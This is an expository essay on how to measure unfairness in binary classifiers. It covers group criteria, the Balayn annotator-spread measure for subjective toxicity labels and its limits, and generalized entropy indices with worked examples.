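# What a Measure of Unfairness in Classifiers Should Do

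## Error rates, groups and gaps

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. A binary classifier gives one of two labels, positive or negative, which might stand for lend or refuse, or for diseased or healthy. Such decisions are still common where the stakes are high. *Fairmetrics* (2025), which describes a software package for checking them, gives loan approval, hiring and disease screening as examples. Most classifiers learn from records of past cases. A classifier built this way can make more mistakes about one group of people than about another, or accept one group far more often, without anyone intending it.

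A measure of unfairness is a number that expresses how large such a difference is. Researchers have proposed dozens of these measures. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require developers of many high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how to measure that bias.

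A measure of unfairness is still needed when people's group is hidden from the classifier. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of browsing histories. A visit to one website is only weakly related to a person's sex, but hundreds of visits together predict it well. A classifier trained without the "sex" column can therefore infer sex from the other columns, and if sex helped it predict before, it will usually make nearly the same decisions. So an auditor has to look at the decisions each group receives.

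### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

Many binary classifiers work in two stages. The first produces a score, which rises with the estimated chance that the case is truly positive. The second labels the case positive if its score is above a threshold.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the score is the true probability and both kinds are equally bad, a threshold of 1/2 gives the fewest errors. Suppose instead that a lender loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. At a score of s, the expected gain from lending is s and the expected loss is 6(1 − s), so lending is profitable only when s is above 6/7, or about 0.86. With a higher threshold, the lender approves fewer people who will default but also rejects more who would have repaid.

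An evaluator tests the finished classifier on an evaluation dataset, a set of cases whose true labels are already known. Each case has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a truly positive person whom the classifier labels positive, and a false negative is a truly positive person whom it labels negative. A false positive is a truly negative person whom it labels positive, and a true negative is a truly negative person whom it labels negative. The confusion matrix is a table of how many cases had each outcome.

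A positive label can help or harm the person who receives it. In lending and hiring, it usually brings the loan or the job. In predicting crime, it usually marks the person as high risk, so a false positive is someone who would not have reoffended but may stay in jail. *Classification* calls this inversion a frequent source of confusion. In the example that follows, "truly positive" means the applicant would repay, and the positive label means the applicant gets the loan.

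Groups A and B have 100 applicants each. In A, 50 are truly positive; in B, 20 are. One classifier judges them all, with these results:

| | A: accepted | A: refused | B: accepted | B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Truly negative | 5 | 45 | 8 | 72 |

TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Six rates are calculated from these counts. The gap in a rate is the difference between the two groups' values, in percentage points.

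| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 30 |
| Acceptance rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.45 | 0.24 | 21 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.89 | 0.67 | 22 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 0.85 | 0.88 | 3 |

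The base rate is the share of the group whose true label is positive, so it doesn't depend on the classifier. The acceptance rate is the share of the group that the classifier labels positive. The true positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both have TP in the numerator. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay a loan that get one. Precision is the share of borrowers who repay.

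Precision and true positive rate can differ widely. Grazioso and colleagues imagine a test that clears all 90 healthy patients in a sample and detects 1 of the 10 sick ones. Its precision is 100 percent, because its only positive result was correct, but its true positive rate is 10 percent. Its accuracy is 91 percent, even though it misses 9 of the 10 sick patients. General performance, meaning how well a classifier does overall, therefore depends a good deal on which metric the application uses. In the loan example, accuracy over all 200 applicants is 0.865.

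Identical error rates give different precision in the two groups because the groups have different shares of truly positive people. A has 50 truly negative people, so a false positive rate of 0.1 yields 5 bad loans beside 40 good ones. B has 80, so the same rate yields 8 bad loans beside only 16 good ones. If half of B were truly positive, as in A, its precision would also be 0.89. Accuracy is slightly higher in B because the classifier correctly classifies 90 percent of truly negative people but only 80 percent of truly positive people, and B has more truly negative people.

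### Three families of criteria

This classifier treats the two groups equally if we compare their true positive rates, which are identical, but not if we compare acceptance rates or precision, which each differ by more than 20 percentage points. Nearly all the criteria that compare groups are closely related to one of three, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call independence, separation and sufficiency.

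**Independence**, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates. It doesn't use the true labels, which is an advantage when nobody has or trusts them. The loan classifier fails it by 21 points. A perfect classifier, one that accepted exactly the people who would repay, would fail it by more because it would accept 50 of A and 20 of B, a gap of 30.

The older objection is that a decision-maker can satisfy independence and still treat one group badly. Suppose the lender keeps its 45 well-chosen borrowers in A and picks 45 people from B at random. The acceptance rates are now equal, but on average only 9 of the 45 in B will repay, and 11 of the 20 people in B who would repay a loan don't get one. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) notes that this can happen without malice when the developer has little or no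 data on one group. The harm may also last, since B now has a record of defaults that can count against its members when they apply to later lenders or are scored by later classifiers.

Real credit scores show a milder form of the same thing. *Classification* uses data on about 174,000 Americans from 2003 and sets a separate threshold for each racial group to maximize the lender's profit while keeping acceptance rates equal. The false positive rate among Black borrowers is then more than three times the rate among Asian borrowers.

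**Separation** requires equal error rates, meaning that every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues introduced it as equalized odds, along with equal opportunity, a weaker version that requires only equal true positive rates. The loan classifier satisfies both, and an applicant who would repay has an 80 percent chance of a loan in either group. Any perfect classifier also satisfies both.

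There are two main complaints against separation. The first is that it treats the true label as a record of what people deserve, when in many datasets the label reflects past injustice. The second is that when base rates differ, the most accurate classifier generally has unequal error rates, so equalising them can leave a group with worse predictions than it could have had. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan answer the second complaint by asking whom the mistakes harm. Higher error rates for a group that is already badly off are a harm even when no available classifier could do better, and they may be a reason not to use a classifier.

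**Sufficiency** requires that a given label be equally likely to be correct in every group, which matters to anyone who relies on the label. For the positive label, this means equal precision. The loan classifier fails by 22 points, since 89 percent of approvals are correct in A and 67 percent in B. Full sufficiency also covers refusals, which are correct less often in A (45 of 55, or 82 percent) than in B (72 of 76, or 95 percent).

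Ordinary training often produces a score that satisfies sufficiency, even when no one aims for it. Sufficiency is practically the same property as calibration by group, which means that in every group, 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model to predict income from US census data, took no steps to make it fair, and found it close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Applying a threshold to the score usually breaks sufficiency, because accepted people in one group may score far above the threshold while those in another score just over it. Accepted people in the two groups then turn out positive at different rates.

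Papers differ on where equal accuracy belongs in the scheme. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) place it under independence in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, while Grazioso and colleagues treat it as a separate condition and warn against relying on it alone. In their example, one of two men and one of two women can repay a loan. A classifier that approves both men and refuses both women is 50 percent accurate for each sex.

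Several researchers have proved that when base rates differ, a classifier that makes any false positives cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency, so somebody has to choose between them. All three families compare groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) instead proposes individual fairness, which requires that any two people who are similar for the task receive similar treatment. Somebody must supply the metric that defines similarity.

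### From conditions to measures

Stated as equalities, these criteria are fairness conditions, which a classifier either meets or fails. In practice almost every classifier fails, if only by a little. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, objected that a yes-or-no answer is no help to someone who must choose between two classifiers that both fail. They illustrate this with ten people in three groups and two classifiers with these rates:

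| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate in the three groups | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 0, 0.67, 0 | 1, 0.33, 1 |
| False negative rate (share of the truly positive whom it refuses) | 0, 1, 0.33 | 1, 1, 0.33 |

Both classifiers violate separation. One way to compare them is to take the largest difference in a rate between any two groups. By this measure, they tie on false positive rate, at 67 percentage points. The first is worse on false negative rate, with 100 points against 67, and the second is worse on acceptance rate, with 50 points against 0. The sizes of these gaps mean little, because the groups are so small that one person's label can move a rate from 0 to 1. But the ranking can also change with the choice of rate when groups are large, so anyone using such a measure has to decide which rate to compare.

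The simplest measure is the difference in rates between groups. Brzezinski and colleagues rewrite six common fairness conditions as differences between a protected group, the one at risk of discrimination, and everyone else. The result lies between −1 and 1, where zero means perfect fairness and the sign shows which group has the higher rate. Grazioso and colleagues drop the sign and, when there are more than two groups, report the largest gap between any pair. Their measure ranges from 0 to 1. Because it reflects only the largest gap, a classifier that disadvantages one of ten groups can score the same as one that disadvantages five.

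Ratios are the main alternative. The best known is the 80 percent rule from American law on disparate impact, which concerns rules that look neutral but harm one group more. As Pessach and Shmueli (2020) describe the rule, every group's acceptance rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. The loan classifier's ratio is 24/45, or 53 percent. The legal background may be changing. In October 2026 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

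A ratio and a gap can make the same decisions look quite different. Acceptance rates of 2 percent and 1 percent are one point apart, but their ratio is one half. Ratios also change when we count refusals instead of acceptances. The loan classifier refuses 55 percent of A and 76 percent of B, a ratio of 0.72, while the gap is 21 points either way. Brzezinski and colleagues prefer differences, partly because they are easier to interpret and less prone to division by zero.

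Setting a tolerance, the largest gap that still passes, turns a measure back into a condition. With a tolerance of 5 points, the loan classifier passes on error rates and accuracy but fails on acceptance and precision. The arithmetic gives no reason to choose 5 points over 2 or 10.

So there are many numbers to choose from, and the choice needs some standard. Balayn, Szlávik and Bozzon (2019), in *Unfairness towards subjective opinions in Machine Learning*, listed five requirements, which in plain words come to these questions:

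1. Does the number express how much unfairness there is, so that two unfair classifiers can be compared?
2. Does it come with a figure for general performance, given that a classifier can be equally useless to everyone?
3. Is it independent of the evaluation dataset, or would another set of cases give the same classifier a different score?
4. Can the people who apply it build it on the performance metric that matters to them, such as missed diagnoses in a hospital or bad loans in a bank?
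5. Does it help them find out where the unfairness comes from?

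## The five requirements and the measure proposed with them

Balayn and colleagues wrote their list for tasks in which people can reasonably disagree about the correct label, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, a film clip violent or a photograph beautiful. These judgments depend partly on who is making them, so a classifier that gives everyone the same answer will suit some people better than others.

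Their example is toxicity in Wikipedia discussions. About ten annotators, paid online to label text, rated each of 100,000 comments. Even after the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed on 61 percent of the comments. One comment asked for figures linking the ozone hole to cancer and warned that the article would otherwise be biased. A fifth of its annotators called it toxic.

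Developers usually keep only the majority's label, on the assumption that anyone who disagrees has made a mistake. In *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, Balayn and Bozzon (2019) removed likely spammers from the same data and found that only 10.5 percent of the remaining annotators always agreed with the majority. About half disagreed with it around 15 percent of the time. A classifier trained on majority labels can therefore be repeatedly wrong about what the same people find toxic, and a test on majority labels will not show it.

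Balayn and colleagues call this opinion exclusion, and they define a model as unfair when its performance is unequal across its users, the people who will read the filtered comments. Since no data exist on those readers, the annotators stand in for them. The true label here depends on the user, unlike in the loan example, where each applicant had one true label. A prediction is correct for a user if it matches the label that user gave.

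### The reason for each requirement

The researchers wanted a number that developers could compare between models and try to reduce, and ordinary metrics were not enough. The measure began in Balayn's 2018 master's thesis, *On the fairness of crowdsourced training data and Machine Learning models*. The thesis compared four toxicity classifiers that should have differed in how well they served minority opinions, but all four had the same overall accuracy of 69 percent.

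The second requirement, a figure for general performance, would expose a classifier that flips a coin, which is right half the time for everybody.

A measure that doesn't depend on the evaluation dataset would let researchers compare models tested on different data. Plain accuracy doesn't allow this, because a classifier that predicts the majority's label does well on comments everybody reads the same way and worse on contested ones. Its accuracy therefore depends on how many of each the dataset contains.

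The thesis lists only four requirements, leaving out the requirement that practitioners can choose the performance metric. Its experiments support adding it, because for several groups of annotators, one model had higher accuracy than another but a lower true positive rate. The choice of metric should therefore depend on what the model is for. The last requirement, insight into causes, is meant to help developers decide what to fix and how, for example by collecting more labels from people for whom the model works badly.

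### How the measure works

The evaluator first calculates each annotator's disagreement rate, the share of that person's labels that differ from the majority's label for the same comment. Someone who labelled 200 comments and differed from the majority on 30 has a rate of 0.15. The evaluator then groups annotators by this rate.

Next the evaluator computes the classifier's performance for every annotator separately, by whatever metric the application needs, and takes the mean within each group. If there are K groups with means m₁ to m_K, the two final figures are:

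- performance: M = (m₁ + … + m_K) / K
- unfairness: the spread, √( [(m₁ − M)² + … + (m_K − M)²] / K )

Six annotators are enough for an example:

| Group (disagreement rate) | Accuracy for each annotator | Group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 0.85, 0.81, 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.74, 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Above 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Performance is the mean of the three group means, 0.70. The group means differ from it by 0.12, 0.02 and −0.14, which gives a spread of 0.11.

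The definition is about individual users, so Balayn first plotted accuracy for each user separately. The plots showed inequality, but they did not clearly separate the models, and their shape depended on how many hard comments the dataset contained. She then grouped users, hoping that groups with the same range of disagreement rates would be comparable across datasets.

### The toxicity experiment

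Balayn and colleagues tried the measure on two classifiers. Both used logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features of the input and converts the total into a probability. They trained Model 1 on the comments and their majority labels. They trained Model 2 on the individual labels and added the annotator's age, gender and education to its input, which psychologists have linked to how people judge hostile speech. For comparison, they included a hypothetical model that reproduces every annotator's labels exactly.

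Balayn and Bozzon reported the same experiment with a second grouping, by demographic category. They subtracted the spread from 1, so that a higher score meant a fairer model; the table converts their figures back. (They print a score of 0 for the perfect model, but by their own definition it should be 1.)

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by disagreement: unfairness | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0 |
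| Grouped by disagreement: performance | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Grouped by demographics: unfairness | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Grouped by demographics: performance | 0.68 | 0.63 | 1 |

When annotators are grouped by how much they disagree with the majority, the two models perform equally well on average, but Model 1's performance varies more between groups, as the researchers expected. Model 1 is least accurate for the people who disagree most with the majority. Model 2 is more accurate for them than Model 1 is, but still less accurate than it is for everyone else.

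Grouping by demographics reverses the ranking. Model 1 has no information about who is reading, and people disagree with the majority about equally often in every demographic category, so its mistakes are spread evenly across the categories. Model 2 adapts its predictions to age, gender and education, and adapts better for the categories that supplied more training data. The dataset had 1,862 annotators aged 18 to 30 and only 30 over 60. A developer who wanted to protect minority opinions would choose Model 2, and one who worried about discrimination by age or sex would choose Model 1.

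Balayn and colleagues suggest such regroupings as a way to find causes. They assume that models are unfair mainly because some opinions are hard to predict, and they propose looking for the difficulty in three places:

- Ambiguous comments. The evaluator groups comments by how much their annotators disagreed. Low accuracy on the contested ones suggests that the model has trouble working out what anyone thinks of them.
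- Unpopular labels. The evaluator groups labels by the share of annotators who gave the same label to the same comment. A model sees popular labels more often in training, so it should predict them better.
- Types of user. The evaluator groups people by a characteristic such as age, to see whether the model serves one category at the expense of another.

### Whether the measure meets the requirements

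The workshop paper concludes that the method meets its requirements. This is truer of some than of others.

The measure does produce a number that ranks models, but the number is hard to interpret on its own, partly because its scale is unclear. The thesis gives the maximum as 1, but the most unequal case, two groups with accuracies of 0 and 1, has a spread of 0.5 under the formula above. The thesis also divides by K − 1 instead of K, and the workshop paper doesn't specify which it uses. The choice hardly matters with ten groups, but with two groups at 0.8 and 0.5, dividing by K − 1 raises the unfairness from 0.15 to 0.21.

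Different kinds of inequality can also have the same spread. If a model were more accurate for dissenters than for people who follow the majority, its score could equal Model 1's, and only the chart would show the difference. Inequality within a group does not affect the score, because two people with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same mean as two people at 0.7. Balayn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding measures of individual fairness.

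The measure does better on one part of independence. Each group counts equally however many people it contains, so a change in group sizes leaves the score alone. Suppose the classifier is 80 percent accurate for people who usually agree with the majority and 50 percent accurate for people who often don't:

| Share of annotators in the two groups | Average accuracy per person | Performance (M) | Unfairness |
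|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

This stability conflicts with the second requirement. In the first row, the average person gets 77 percent accuracy, but the reported performance is 65 percent. Group sizes in the thesis were far more unequal than in that row. People who very often agreed with the majority made up 64 percent of users, and those who disagreed 30 to 40 percent of the time made up 0.38 percent. If the calculation treats each as a group, they count equally, and the accuracy of such a tiny group is partly luck. The same effect appears in the experiment, where Model 2's reported performance falls from 0.68 to 0.63 when the grouping changes, although its predictions stay the same.

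Datasets also differ in which annotators took part, and this affects the score. A classifier that always predicts the majority's label has an accuracy for each annotator of 1 minus that person's disagreement rate. If the annotators' rates run from 0 to 0.40 and the evaluator makes five groups of equal width, the group accuracies are about 0.96, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.64, and the unfairness is 0.11. If another dataset has no annotators with rates above 0.20, the same five-way division gives accuracies from 0.98 down to 0.82 and an unfairness of 0.06. Keeping the original group boundaries and leaving out the empty groups also gives about 0.06. The score is about half as large because the second dataset lacks the annotators for whom the classifier is least accurate.

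The thesis contains a similar result with real data. For a model trained on majority labels, the spread was 0.083 across all disagreement rates, which went up to 0.39. When Balayn left out annotators with rates above 0.30, the spread fell to 0.058 and the performance figure rose from 0.64 to 0.69. Balayn and Bozzon also warn that both of their models would look unbiased if the dataset contained only annotators who mostly agree with the majority.

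Even removing spammers affects who is in the pool. Balayn used CrowdTruth, a method that scores annotators partly by how much they agree with others, and excluded about 50 of 4,301. The method could identify people who seemed to answer at random, but it could not distinguish those who made occasional mistakes from those with unusual but sincere views. A stricter cut-off would therefore have removed some of the dissenters whom the measure is supposed to protect.

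The choice of comments matters as well. Suppose two people always agree with the majority about clear comments, but on ambiguous ones the first disagrees with it 10 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. If half the comments are ambiguous, a classifier that always predicts the majority view is 95 percent accurate for the first person and 70 percent for the second, a spread of 0.125. If only a fifth are ambiguous, it is 98 and 88 percent accurate, and the spread is 0.05, even though neither person's opinions have changed. Fixed group boundaries don't solve this, because the second person's overall disagreement rate drops from 0.30 to 0.12 and they move to a different group.

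Finally, the evaluator has to decide where to divide the groups. Suppose a classifier is 90 percent accurate for 80 people, 70 percent accurate for 15 and 50 percent accurate for 5. With three groups, the spread is 0.16. Merging the 15 with the 5 lowers it to 0.13, while merging the 15 with the 80 raises it to 0.18. If everyone is in one group, the spread is zero. Merging also makes group sizes matter again, because the mean of a merged group depends on how many people came from each original group. Balayn found that the number of groups made little difference as long as there were several of equal width, and she settled on ten. Balayn and Bozzon used five.

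The thesis is more cautious than the workshop paper on this point. It calls the measure "almost independent of the test set" and proposes that evaluators state the range of disagreement rates they used. Balayn and Bozzon likewise recommend publishing the range, the make-up of the groups and each group's score. This information is useful because it lets a reader tell whether two scores are comparable, but it falls well short of making the measure independent of the test set.

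The fourth requirement causes less trouble, because the evaluator can use any metric that can be calculated for a single person. Some metrics can't be calculated for everyone, though. An annotator who never labelled anything toxic, for instance, has no true positive rate. The evaluator can also average several metrics, but this can hide a disparity in one of them.

The charts show where performance is low, but not why. Balayn and colleagues suggest collecting more data from the badly served annotators, which assumes that a shortage of data is the cause. Their experiment didn't test this. They also recommend user studies to check whether developers understand the charts, and trials to check whether the charts help anyone reduce unfairness.

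### Evaluation against individual annotators since 2019

The disagreement rate counts every departure from the majority as a difference of opinion, but people also contradict themselves. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tries to separate the two by judging a classifier against each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked many times. It estimates how often people depart from their primary label using cases in which someone unknowingly labelled the same comment twice. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has a probability p of departing from the primary label, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Among comments on which 55 to 60 percent of annotators agreed, repeat answers differed 29 percent of the time, so p was about 18 percent.

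The average p was 12 percent over the whole dataset, which is a newer and larger collection of comments than the Wikipedia one. If the Wikipedia annotators were about as inconsistent, much of their typical 15 percent disagreement with the majority may have been due to inconsistency. Some people in the high-disagreement groups would then be careless, and no classifier could predict their labels well.

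Gordon and colleagues still found much real disagreement after this correction. They scored classifiers by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A leading type of toxicity model scored 0.97 against majority labels but 0.73 against primary labels. Even a classifier that always matched the majority scored only 0.73 against primary labels. Such a classifier was 99.7 percent accurate at working out which meaning of a word a sentence uses, a task with little disagreement.

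These results limit any classifier that gives everyone the same answer. Balayn and colleagues proposed avoiding this limit by predicting a label for each pair of comment and reader, so that a child and an adult could have different filters. This works when each reader has a personal filter, but Gordon and colleagues point out that platforms often have to make one decision for everyone, such as whether to delete a comment, and that some users will then disagree with it however well the model predicts their individual views.

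Predicting individual labels has since become a standard task. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted how each named annotator had labelled a text. For yes-or-no labels, a system's error rate was the share of annotators whose label it got wrong on each text, averaged over texts. On a set of online exchanges that 506 annotators had judged for irony, the winning system had an error rate of 0.289. Always guessing the most common label gave 0.316, and no other team did significantly better than this baseline. Systems did much better on two datasets with only four annotators each, where they could also use the annotators' written explanations. On one of these, the best error rate was 0.124, against 0.345 for guessing the most common label.

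All the annotators in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show how well such systems work for new users, which most applications would need to handle. Its scoring also did not include anything like the spread, so an error of 0.30 could mean 0.30 for everyone, or 0.10 for two thirds of the annotators and 0.70 for the rest.

*Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) at least gives every annotator equal weight, by computing a score for each and taking the plain mean. The usual alternative is to pool all the labels, which gives more weight to people who labelled more. If a model is 80 percent accurate for someone with 900 labels and 50 percent accurate for someone with 100, pooling gives 77 percent and the plain mean gives 65. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) trains separate models for annotators, or for clusters of annotators who tend to agree,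 but takes a majority vote of their predictions before the final evaluation. A minority can therefore still be outvoted, as it can when the labels themselves are decided by majority vote. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most fairness evaluations in this area only describe differences between annotators. It recommends adapting criteria such as statistical parity, so that researchers have to specify what kind of fairness they want.

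The pattern in the 2019 chart now has much broader support. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual ratings on 46 English datasets. It measured an annotator's disagreement as the share of other annotators who rated the same text differently, which avoids the majority vote. Squared prediction error, scaled so that 1 is the square of the full rating range, rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation that an annotator's disagreement was above their dataset's average. With yes-or-no labels and predictions, that would mean 2.5 more mistakes per hundred. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

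They had also expected worse predictions for people who had supplied fewer labels, but found no significant effect. This counts against the advice to collect more data from annotators whose ratings a model predicts poorly, though not conclusively, because the study compared existing annotators and never added or removed anyone's labels. The effect of having few labels probably also depends on the kind of model. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, people with few labels did get weaker models, but each model learned from one person's labels alone. Many of the algorithms that Lowmanstone and colleagues tested learn from all annotators together, so they can predict someone's ratings partly from those of similar people. That helps less if hardly anyone in the dataset shares the person's views.

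## The view that unfairness is inequality of benefit

Economists face a similar problem with incomes. No country is perfectly equal, so they measure how unequal each one is with inequality indices, formulas that turn everyone's income into a single number. Speicher and colleagues proposed doing the same for classifiers. The evaluator assigns each person a benefit, a number for how well the classifier's decision turned out for them, and then calculates how unequal the benefits are.

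The resulting score works for any number of groups and any kind of classifier, and it counts harm that doesn't show up in group averages. If a bank wrongly refuses as many good applicants in one group as in the other, the gap between the groups is zero, but those applicants still have a complaint. The individual fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues doesn't depend on groups either, but Speicher and colleagues object that it ignores what people deserve. Releasing every defendant before trial satisfies the condition, because similar people get the same decision. Reversing all the labels of a classifier that meets the condition also satisfies it, even if the new classifier releases exactly those defendants who will break their bail terms.

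### Benefit functions

A benefit function assigns a number to each of the four outcomes, and different numbers correspond to different ideas of fairness. The table lists the functions that Speicher and colleagues match to common conditions, and the mean benefit each function gives the two groups in the loan example. Throughout the table, a positive label is good for the person, and a dash marks people whom the condition ignores.

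| Condition | TP | TN | FP | FN | Mean in A | Mean in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal acceptance rates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Equal true positive rates | 1 | – | – | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Equal false positive rates | – | 1 | 0 | – | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Equal precision | 1 | – | 0 | – | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Equal accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Individuals get what they deserve | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

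The last row is their own proposal. With labels coded as 1 and 0, the benefit is the prediction minus the true label, plus 1. People who get the label they deserve have a benefit of 1, those accepted undeservedly have 2, and those refused undeservedly have 0. Adding 1 avoids negative numbers, which don't work in many inequality indices.

The evaluator must also decide whose view of the outcome counts. A defendant always prefers to be labelled low-risk, whereas society wants the label to be correct. Society may also consider releasing a dangerous person worse than detaining a harmless one, or the reverse.

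### The axioms and the index

Economists narrow down the possible indices with axioms, properties that any reasonable measure should have. Speicher and colleagues borrow five, which serve some of the five requirements of Balayn and colleagues better than others:

| Axiom | What it requires | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Only the benefits matter, not who receives them | Quantifying unfairness: classifiers that produce the same set of benefits tie |
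| Population invariance | Duplicating everyone in the data leaves the score unchanged | Independence from the dataset, as far as size goes |
| Transfer principle | Moving benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, lowers the score | Quantifying unfairness: the number moves in the right direction |
| Zero at equality | The score is zero when everyone has the same benefit | Quantifying unfairness: the scale has a fixed starting point |
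| Subgroup decomposability | The score is the sum of a part between groups and a part within them | Insight into causes, as far as showing where the inequality lies |

The benefit function, rather than an axiom, lets users choose the performance metric, as required. No axiom provides a figure for general performance, and population invariance does little for a dataset that contains different kinds of people. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* that the score on a large enough random sample will probably be close to the score for its population, but this too assumes that the sample comes from the right population.

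Speicher and colleagues chose the generalized entropy indices. For n people with benefits b₁ to bₙ and mean benefit μ, the index is

E = 1 / (n α (α − 1)) × Σ [ (bᵢ/μ)^α − 1 ]

where α is an exponent that the evaluator picks, other than 0 or 1, which have formulas of their own. With α = 2, the setting in their experiments, E is half the variance of the benefits divided by the square of their mean. The index satisfies all five axioms and is also scale-invariant, so multiplying everyone's benefit by the same number changes nothing. In 1980 the economist Anthony Shorrocks showed that no other smooth family of indices combines these properties. The better-known Gini index, for example, is not decomposable.

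Shorrocks's result leaves the exponent open, and the exponent can decide which classifier looks worse. Take two classifiers that each judge 100 people. One wrongly refuses 10 and the other wrongly accepts 20, and neither makes other mistakes. With benefits of 0, 1 and 2, they score as follows:

| Exponent | 10 wrongly refused | 20 wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the Theil index) | 0.105 | 0.049 |
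| 2 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.065 |

A higher exponent gives more weight to people at the top of the distribution, who here are the ones accepted undeservedly. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) uses this to distinguish inequality in which many people have almost no access to knowledge from inequality in which a few have far more than everyone else.

An evaluator most worried about wrongful refusals would want a low exponent, but with an exponent of 0 the formula takes the logarithm of each benefit, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Economists have the same problem with zero incomes, which the World Bank's inequality database replaces with 1, according to *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026). The problem is more serious for classifiers because everyone they wrongly refuse has a benefit of zero.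 Jin and colleagues avoid it by setting every benefit to at least 1.

Economists also know what a typical score is. The same paper reports that the Theil index of income in the United States was 0.31 in 2024, equal to the median of 210 economies, and that nine tenths of those economies lay between 0.13 and 0.66. A classifier's score is harder to interpret because its size depends on benefit values that somebody invented. *Fairboard* (2026), a framework for checking healthcare models, applies seven indices, including the Gini, Theil and generalized entropy indices, to a model's performance across patients.

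### Between groups and within them

To find the between-group part, the evaluator replaces each person's benefit with their group's mean and calculates the index again. The within-group part is a weighted sum of each group's own index. If group g has n_g people and mean benefit μ_g, then

E = Σ (n_g/n) (μ_g/μ)^α E_g + 1 / (α (α − 1)) × Σ (n_g/n) [ (μ_g/μ)^α − 1 ]

where E_g is the index calculated for group g alone. The first sum is the within-group part and the second term is the between-group part.

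Speicher and colleagues' example of ten people in three groups shows why the split matters. The error rates couldn't settle which of the two classifiers, C1 or C2, was more unfair. These are the benefits:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: benefits | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| C1: mean | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| C2: benefits | 0, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 1 |
| C2: mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

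The overall mean benefit is 1 for both classifiers, so with an exponent of 2 the index is half the amount by which the average squared benefit exceeds 1. That average is 1.4 for C1 and 1.6 for C2. If each person's benefit is replaced by their group's mean, the average squared benefit is 1.05 for C1 and 1 for C2.

| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total unfairness | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Between groups | 0.025 | 0 |
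| Within groups | 0.175 | 0.3 |
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.4 |

An auditor who looked only at differences between groups would choose C2, which makes more mistakes and treats individuals more unequally. C2 has no between-group unfairness because it wrongly accepts as many people in each group as it wrongly refuses, so the gains and losses cancel. It still misjudges everyone in group 1 and only half of the other two groups. Jin and colleagues define a stricter condition, equal prediction, under which every group has the same share of false positives and the same share of false negatives. Equal prediction is sufficient for zero between-group unfairness but, as C2 shows, not necessary.

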